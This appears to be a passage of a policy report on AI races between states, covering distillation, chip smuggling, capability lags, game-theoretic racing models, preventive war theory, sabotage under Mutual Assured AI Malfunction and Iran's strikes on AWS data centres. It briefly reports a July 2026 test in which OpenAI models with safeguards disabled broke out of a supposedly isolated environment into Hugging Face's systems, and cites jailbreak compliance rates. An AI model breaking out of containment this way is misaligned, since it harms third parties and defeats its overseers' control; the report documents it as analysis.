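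It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese AI. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and neither its figures nor those of the agencies measure this contribution, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Distillation saves research and computing power, but the copy is usually somewhat weaker than the original, and a laboratory needs some way to query a model to copy it. Blocking fraudulent accounts is only a partial defence, because some foreign buyers purchase logs of legitimate customers' conversations. When the US government withdraws a model from foreigners, it also makes that model harder to distil, which may make future cut-offs more tempting.

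### Smuggled chips and stolen designs

Chinese companies cannot legally buy all the chips they want. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which needed a licence for export to China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, about two per cent of the number South Korea plans to install.

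The total trade in smuggled chips is much larger, but nobody knows how large. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for CNAS that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling can add to a country's computing power, but it is a poor basis for a national programme. A large data centre needs thousands of matching processors at about the same time, but smuggled supplies are irregular, and the manufacturer will not repair the chips.

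States can use espionage to get technology they cannot buy. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. Such documents can save engineers years of trial and error, but stealing them does not provide the factories that make the chips or the experience of the people who wrote the documents. No competing system is known to have resulted from Ding's theft.

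A state that stole a model's weights would have the finished system immediately. It would match the leader only until the leader's next model, so a state that relied on espionage would have to keep stealing. Middle powers allied with the United States have little reason to try, since they can buy chips legally and would risk the alliance if caught.

### What a lag of months is worth

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates predate Mythos, and the gap in a field that matters for security can be larger than the average across many tests.

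In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3 and the leading American models could attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Another test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use one to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

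In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could finish a simulated attack on a company, and that the best could complete just over half of it. If the two simulations were about equally hard, Kimi K3 was roughly four to six months behind.

The faster the frontier moves, the more a fixed delay puts a follower at a disadvantage. Suppose the length of task that the best model can complete doubles at a steady rate, and a follower is always six months behind. If the doubling time is seven months, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's can. With a doubling time of four months, the ratio is about 2.8, and with two months it is eight.

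The real lag may also be longer than the measured one because companies use new models internally before releasing them. If the leader uses a model internally for three months before release, a follower three months behind the released models is six months behind the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar delay between AI companies and finds that it makes them more tempted to break an agreement to slow down, since the cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

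A six-month lag does little harm for most economic purposes, because companies take longer than that to change how they work. It is more serious in cyber defence, where a hospital using a six-month-old model may miss flaws that an attacker using the latest one can find.

Others doubt that leads in AI last long. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. But scores on a fixed test tend to bunch together as they near the maximum, so the leader may still be well ahead on harder tasks.

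### A frontier project or fast following

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues for a full-scale project by the middle powers. He wrote it just after the June cut-off, having earlier been sceptical of such plans. He assumes that the best systems may give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. He also assumes that no ally can rely on access to American AI, because Washington may withdraw it for domestic reasons without considering the effect abroad. If both assumptions hold and no cheaper kind of AI emerges, a middle power needs its own frontier AI whatever it costs.

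Leicht thinks no single middle power could do this, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia that would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea. Europe would bring most of the money, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. He expects the United States to put pressure on the group through trade and security, and to tempt individual members to leave by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls. The members would therefore have to commit most of their money and staff in advance, in a way they could not easily reverse.

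Leicht presents the essay as both a plan and a possible demonstration that the plan would not work. He notes that even companies close to the frontier have struggled, with Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, renting computing power to its competitor Anthropic. Governments could accept commercial losses that a company could not, but they could not make up for lost time as easily. The project makes most sense if progress is fast and the gap is large, which is also when it would be most likely to finish too late. The coalition would also need advanced chips, mostly from American designers, while defying American pressure.

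A state can instead stay behind the frontier and concentrate on using AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Horowitz's theory supports this argument, because reorganisation is a bigger obstacle to adoption than money. Such a state can use open-weight models, and rent closed ones while it has access, for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier project.

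Fast following fails if the frontier premium becomes large or companies stop publishing good models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments to keep their options open while they do not know which future they face. This favours buying computing capacity and training engineers, which would be useful under either strategy. Fast following currently looks better for most middle powers, because the June cut-off lasted only 18 days and capable open-weight models exist. A longer cut-off, or a widening gap in cyber capability, would strengthen Leicht's case.

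### Why racing might make AI less safe

Powerful AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so governments in a race have a reason to take risks. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad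 as a disaster.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), provided this is below 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, while with five teams the risk is 80 per cent.

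More information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. When both teams' capabilities are known to all, the more capable team always wins, but it cuts safety most when the other is close behind. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), finds, however, that full public information is usually safer than each state knowing only its own capability, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is a race in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

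### When the laggard takes more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the weaker team never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, presents a model in which the weaker side can win by taking more risk. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it at any point. Deploying a more capable version raises a state's chance of winning, but deploying at the limit of its knowledge raises the risk of a disaster that harms both. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

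A simplified example shows when a state that is behind in AI would risk deploying a system. Suppose the state is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it will win, lose or cause a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent.

| Laggard's situation | Enmity (e) | Chance of winning | Chance of neither outcome | Value of deploying | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
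| Capable, bitter rivalry | 0.6 | 30% | 50% | −0.50 | −0.60 | Deploy |
| Capable, milder rivalry | 0.3 | 30% | 50% | −0.35 | −0.30 | Wait |
| Weak, bitter rivalry | 0.6 | 5% | 75% | −0.65 | −0.60 | Wait |

In the first row, deploying is worth (0.2 × −1) + (0.5 × −0.6) = −0.50, which is better than a certain loss at −0.60. Only a laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable takes the risk. If it caught up with the leader, it could deploy an equally capable version more safely, for example at a 5 per cent risk of disaster. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which such a laggard is far behind. In the full model, the leader may also take more risk, because it wants to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

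Making a technology safer can raise the overall danger. In one example with mild enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if its disaster risk is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both hold back while one of them is behind. A modest safety improvement could therefore lead them to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone, though large improvements still reduce the overall danger.

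By this logic, China would be the most dangerous laggard, because it is close enough to the United States to risk a bid to catch up and hostile enough to want to. Most middle powers are either too far behind to win or too friendly with the United States to regard its victory as a catastrophe. The argument's weakest assumption is that one country can win the race decisively. If AI instead brings a series of small advantages, a laggard has less reason to stake everything on one attempt.

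Self-interest can also lead both sides to stop racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries that race accept a safety penalty, set at 15 per cent in the main example, while countries that lose still get part of the benefit if the outcome is safe. A laggard that would lose anyway therefore gains nothing by racing and adding to the danger.

### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested such behaviour on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

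The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an unsafe move by the opponent roughly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but the statistical support was weak and depended on what else the analysis included. Among players who had just moved unsafely, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that laggards are more reckless. In the experiment, the risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

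### The record since 2025

Some trailing developers have been less careful than the leaders. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government and may be biased, but the difference is very large. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the July 2026 tests. In the United States, xAI was trying to catch up with its competitors when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, but it did not publish a safety report until the following month.

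But the leaders have been careless too. In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it wrongly believed was isolated, and the models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the poor isolation and the decision to disable the safeguards. Some trailing developers have worked on safety. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks. Weak safeguards do not prove that racing caused developers to neglect safety, because they can also reflect a lack of staff or a different view of what a model should refuse.

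Governments have more openly cited competition as a reason for lighter rules. In 2025 the US Congress considered, but did not pass, a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states. Supporters warned that the country might otherwise lose to China, reasoning that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Japan and India have also preferred light rules, and ECFR found early in 2026 that most middle powers were putting innovation before regulation.

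Several middle powers have since pushed for AI safety and oversight instead. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop a safer kind of advanced AI, according to Mondaq. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and asked UN members to consider a new international institution. They included the leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain has said it will consider making companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

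The calls for mandatory testing are roughly what Stafford and colleagues would expect from states with little chance of winning the AI race. They do not show that these states are more cautious by nature, since testing would mostly slow American and Chinese companies, and few of the countries that asked for it have a frontier developer of their own.

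## Sabotage and preventive attack on the leader's AI programme

A state that can neither catch up with the leader in AI nor persuade it to slow down might try to stop it by force. It could corrupt the leader's models, cut the power to its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them. An attack is preventive when the attacker strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when that expectation is enough to cause a war.

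### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both would nearly always prefer some division of them to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell asks why states sometimes fail to agree on one. They may misjudge each other because both have reasons to bluff, but Powell thinks this explains too little. Britain grew less willing to meet Hitler's demands as it came to understand them better in the year before August 1939. Powell's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength.

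Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed province. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and p₂ if it waited one period, after which the odds stay the same. War destroys a share d of everything at stake, and the winner keeps the rest for ever. Each state values next period's benefits at δ times this period's, so a permanent income of 1 is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9.

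To the declining state, fighting now is worth p₁(1−d)/(1−δ). If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most all of this period's benefits, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state only has to match what its weakened rival could then get by fighting, which is p₂(1−d)/(1−δ), and the rival discounts that by δ because it comes later. War therefore beats the best peaceful offer when

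p₁(1−d)/(1−δ) > 1 + δp₂(1−d)/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and collecting the terms gives

(1−d)(p₁ − δp₂) > 1 − δ.

In the three cases below, the declining state has an even chance of winning today (p₁ = 0.5) and δ is 0.9, so it fights if the left side exceeds 0.1.

| Case | p₂ | d | Left side | Value of war now | Value of best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decline | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.076 | 4.00 | 4.24 | Peace |
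| Steep decline | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.256 | 4.00 | 2.44 | War |
| Steep decline, ruinous war | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.096 | 1.50 | 1.54 | Peace, narrowly |

In the second case, both states would gain if the rising one gave its rival 0.45 in every period. That would be worth 4.5 to the rival and leave 5.5 for the rising state, while each could expect only 4 from a war. But after one period the rising state could cut the amount to 0.16, and its rival would do no better by fighting. The rival expects this, so it fights while the odds are still even. In the third case the rival faces the same decline but keeps the peace, because a war would leave so little to win.

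The result depends on how hard the rising state would bargain once it was strong. The formula assumes that it would take everything it could, as does Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. (In the chapter, war also destroys all of the current period's benefits, which makes fighting slightly less attractive but changes none of the three results.) In the 2006 article, the rising state can credibly promise its rival everything beyond what it could win for itself by fighting, and war is unavoidable only when (1−d)[p₁ + δ(1−p₂)] > 1. In the second case the left side is 0.976, so a peaceful bargain is still possible. With d at 0.2, the declining state's future odds would have to fall below about 17 per cent to make war unavoidable, compared with about 42 per cent if the rising state bargains as hard as it can.

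Both versions assume that each side knows the odds and that power will shift whatever they do. They also assume that a war eliminates the loser. That fits conquering a province better than sabotaging a data centre, because sabotage only delays the rival's programme and may have to be repeated a few months later. Powell suspects that shifts large enough to cause war are uncommon, since a threatened state can usually offset part of its decline by spending more on arms.

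That spending can be a reason to fight. Suppose a state can hold on to half the benefits for ever, but only by spending 0.15 in each period on its forces. It keeps 0.35 a period, worth 3.5 in all, while a war that it has an even chance of winning, and that destroys a fifth of the total, is worth 4. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war because it can operate even if power never shifts. The same reasoning could apply to a country that had to keep adding launchers and decoys to protect its deterrent against a rival's improving AI.

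The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 20 per cent in six equal steps, one per period, the left side of the first formula would never rise above 0.076. The state would end up as weak as in the second case but would never have reason to fight. So whether an AI lead could provoke a preventive war depends heavily on whether AI progress comes in one jump or many steps.

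### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Power can also shift because a state decides to invest in new weapons, and its rivals may be able to deter the investment. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an argument he developed with Alexandre Debs that such an investment leads to preventive war only if rivals are uncertain whether the state is making it. If they could see the investment perfectly, the state would expect them to attack before the weapons were ready, so it would not invest and there would be no war. Debs and Monteiro applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

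Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use similar reasoning in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". They argue that if a state tried to win a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that expecting this will deter the state from trying. Rivals would have cause to act whether or not the leader kept control of its AI, because an AI that obeyed the leader would threaten their independence and one that escaped control would threaten everyone. They believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that governments only need to recognise and stabilise it.

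The sabotage would escalate in five steps. The first is espionage against a developer's staff, buildings and internal messages. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders steal the model's weights, tamper with its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished system falls short of expectations. The third is overt cyberattacks, which might delete code or shut down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. The fourth is a physical attack on those sites, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary. In the fifth, a state would attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

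Covert sabotage of an AI programme has been likened to Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced the machines, and within a few years it had many more than before. The case shows that a state can damage a well-guarded programme without starting a war, but that the damage may not last.

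Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance which rung of the escalation ladder they would use in response to which actions, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities, keeping AI chips away from reckless governments and opening the most worrying projects to inspection.

### Would the threat work?

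Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubts that either side could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's proponents reply that an attacker would mostly use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and would target one dangerous project. They also think that the defender could not escape attack by building underground. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in through its staff or software.

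This answer makes a convincing case that sabotage is possible, but a weaker one that it would achieve much. A developer with a saved copy of its half-trained model could resume training at another site. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by three. That halves its lead, but the leader now knows that someone is attacking it and will guard its systems better. It may also sabotage the attacker in return, and this could delay the attacker by more than three months.

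Mazarr also finds it hard to imagine that a state could know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in the software of an iPhone or of Slack, a workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was training a forbidden model, though they call this speculative.

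Stolen messages would reveal what a company planned to do, but its own engineers often do not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. Governments have sabotaged programmes on worse information. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos working for Britain blew up equipment at Norway's Vemork plant, which made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Production resumed within months, so American aircraft bombed the plant in November, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. The Allies learned only towards the end of the war that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but they had little to lose by being wrong because they were already fighting Germany.

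Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that it cannot deter a government that never learns of the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, since a sabotaged run may look like bad luck. A government might also blame an ordinary fault on a rival that had done nothing, and retaliate.

The hardest problem is deciding when to attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, because he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. The MAIM paper partly agrees, calling the setting of escalation thresholds a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended one that no technical fix will settle. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, Powell's formula suggests that a rival would rarely have a good reason to attack. But MAIM would not then restrain the leader either,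 because no single step would be worth a war to prevent. The threat of attack is most credible if AI advances in a sudden leap, but rivals would then have the least time to notice it.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Neither side attacked the other in the Cold War because neither could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first successfully. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government watches the other obsessively for signs of a breakthrough. A leader might also race faster, hoping to become strong enough to block an attack before one came.

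The two sides therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues favour understandings against fortifying them, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because a leader whose projects were safe from sabotage could seek a monopoly. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them so that nobody could expect to gain by attacking, along with mutual promises not to attack. Another RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), likewise favours making the American AI industry more resilient rather than trying to limit the pace of progress.

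Mazarr's advice has an obvious flaw for a disadvantaged state. If the leader's data centres are safe and its AI keeps improving, the weaker state loses its last means of stopping the leader and gets only a promise in return. This is the situation that causes the war in Powell's model. MAIM would let the weaker state keep the ability to stop the leader, at the risk of starting a war by mistake. Mazarr's approach is safer if progress is gradual, and MAIM makes more sense if one project could give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

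### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what would push leaders towards a preventive war over AGI. A RAND version of the work, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that the danger depends on leaders' beliefs and is highest if they hold several of them at once.

Leaders might believe that AGI will cause explosive economic growth. If Fearon is right, this belief alone gives a nuclear-armed state little reason to attack. A belief that AGI will bring decisive military advantages is more dangerous because it implies that p₂, the chance of winning later, will be far below p₁. A belief that the change will be rapid adds to the danger because, in the model, gradual steps keep the peace. Leaders might also believe that whoever develops and adopts AGI first will keep the advantage. Without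 this belief, a state that fell behind could expect its odds to recover once it had AGI too, so it would lose much less by waiting.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Disadvantaged states may therefore face a greater risk of attack as they catch up than the leader faces from them.

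The nuclear record fits this conclusion. To show that fear of a rising rival can tempt states to attack, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, a nuclear-armed state would have attacked one without nuclear weapons. Israel was also widely thought to have nuclear weapons when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. These are precedents for a leader stopping a follower, but MAIM depends just as much on followers stopping a leader.

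Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is a closer precedent for a follower. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 per cent of American strength that year to about 30 per cent by 1944, because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme. The United States had also cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan attacked a much richer country because it expected its position to keep getting worse, and it lost disastrously. The United States had no nuclear weapons yet, so Japan's leaders could imagine a limited war ending in a negotiated peace. Russian or Chinese leaders who considered bombing American data centres would have to take nuclear retaliation into account, which would push d close to 1.

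Statistics add little to these cases. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test has to measure how leaders expected their power to change, and most datasets record only the power they had. For AI, the best available evidence is what officials and experts say. According to Mazarr, American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Neither group seems to expect sudden defeat. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single breakthrough appeared close.

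### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iran deliberately attacked large commercial data centres. Its drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, and another drone came down close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

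AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. The explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Several of the country's largest banks reported disruption, as did two payments firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app.

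AWS's Bahrain service was disrupted again later in March after more drone attacks in the area, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not recover any data customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

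Iran also made larger claims. In July its Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). If they did, the missiles hit a cloud region that had been offline since April. In April the Guards had also claimed a strike on a data centre in Dubai linked to Oracle, another American cloud company.

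These attacks show that data centres are vulnerable. A few drones caused damage that AWS had not finished repairing six months later, and the backup system failed because its designers had planned for accidents at one site, not for simultaneous attacks on several. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to be right that a large data centre above ground is very hard to protect from a determined state.

The attacks are much weaker evidence of whether a state would try to stop a rival from developing AI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so the strikes did not risk starting one. The Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the American military there. AWS would not comment. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*, but the military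 has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Even on Iran's account, the aim was to hurt an enemy's current forces, not to limit how capable American AI might become.

Most of the victims were also the wrong targets for slowing an AI programme. The reported failures hit banks and delivery apps in the Gulf, while American companies went on releasing more capable models. The sites were at most a few hundred kilometres from Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons. The main American data centres are about 10,000 kilometres away or more, in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. The only permanent losses were of data that customers had kept in one place. An AI developer that stored copies of its model elsewhere would lose chips and time in such an attack but keep the model.

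The strikes may have more effect on where companies build. The UAE has planned a five-gigawatt data centre complex and expected OpenAI to take a fifth of its capacity. By September 2026, more than a year after the announcement, nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Officials have hinted at building underground or adding defences against drones. The war may not be the only reason for the delay, but a government that hosts American data centres in the hope of getting advanced AI now has to consider that they may be military targets.

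### Which states could attempt it

Most disadvantaged states could not sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme, and many would not want to. Canada, Germany and Japan have capable intelligence services, but they depend too much on American protection to attack an American laboratory. Small states could perhaps recruit an insider, since one well-placed engineer can do a great deal of harm, but they could not withstand American retaliation.

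Iran can strike data centres in its own region. North Korea has no way to bomb a data centre in the United States short of nuclear war, but it has skilled hackers. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Hackers who can rob a well-guarded exchange might also be able to break into an AI company, though North Korea would probably rather steal something it could sell or use than sabotage the company's work.

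China has the means and the strongest motive to sabotage American AI. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, including in the energy and water sectors, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. That is the kind of access an attacker would need to cut off a data centre's power or cooling. China could also stop the supply of the most advanced chips by attacking or blockading Taiwan, where most of them are made, though this would risk a war with the United States and badly damage China's own economy. American hackers could also retaliate against sabotage by targeting China's own large AI industry.

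Russia has less to lose in an exchange of sabotage, because it is so far behind in AI that it has few projects worth attacking. It also seems willing to take risks. Western officials suspected that Russian military intelligence was behind the incendiary parcels that caught fire at DHL depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. The mutual threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction therefore applies best to the United States and China. To deter Russia or North Korea from sabotaging its AI, the United States would have to threaten something other than their AI projects.

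## Bargaining, alignment and hedging instead of arming

Few governments could sabotage American or Chinese AI, and most would much rather use it, which is an important reason to doubt that an AI lead will prompt many states to build up their arms. Weaker states often seek the best terms they can get from a stronger one instead of opposing it.

### The coalition that never formed

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many scholars expected other powers to combine against the United States. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. A coalition seemed possible in 1999, when NATO outraged Russia and China by bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without UN Security Council approval. Simms (2011), in *Introduction*, recalls extensive talk of a Russian-Chinese alliance to contain the United States, but no such alliance followed.

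Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. The United States led in every kind of power, so opposing it would take great effort and would probably fail. Oceans also separated it from the other great powers, whereas earlier coalitions had formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, which could invade their neighbours by land. A new challenger would frighten its own neighbours first, as a stronger China frightens Japan and India. A coalition is also weaker than its members' combined strength suggests, because each member hopes to leave the effort to the others.

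Wohlforth's point about coalitions applies strongly to AI. His point about geography applies less well, because an ocean offers no protection from a cyberattack. An American lead in AI might therefore worry distant countries more than American aircraft carriers did.

The period after 1991 cannot show why other states held back from opposing the United States. Many of those that could have opposed it were its allies, so they may have held back because they felt safe, as Walt's theory would suggest, rather than because they felt outmatched.

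Domestic politics can also stop a state from arming, even against a real enemy. Randall Schweller uses the term underbalancing for cases where a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, ignores it or responds feebly. In *Unanswered Threats*, he argues that this depends on whether leaders agree about the threat, whether they are united, whether society is united and how secure the government is. One of his cases is France between the world wars, where left and right disagreed about whether Germany or communism was the greater danger. Leaders who cannot agree on whether superintelligence is close might be just as slow to respond to a rival's AI.

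But much of what American allies do is "nonbalancing" rather than underbalancing. Stangler explains in a review of *Unanswered Threats* that underbalancing occurs only when the aggressor is dangerous and cannot be appeased. A state that negotiates, keeps its distance or leaves others to counter the threat is nonbalancing, which may be quite sensible. Canada's failure to arm against the United States is an example of nonbalancing.

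Some states did resist American power, through soft balancing over Iraq and, in Russia's case, by developing new ways around missile defences. China's military spending rose every year for three decades and reached about $314 billion in 2024, less than a third of the American total, according to SIPRI. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that American primacy unites adversaries and discourages allies from paying for their own defence. Russia and China declared a partnership with "no limits" in 2022, but no treaty obliges either to fight for the other. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) rejects the common view that American dominance is over.

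The record after 1991 gives good reason to expect American allies and small states to bargain, but little reason to expect restraint from China and Russia, which already arm against the United States.

### Alignment with one power

A state that aligns itself with an AI power offers something that power wants and expects chips and models in return. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends alignment as one of four approaches. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest with this approach. It had money, energy and land for data centres but could not make advanced chips.

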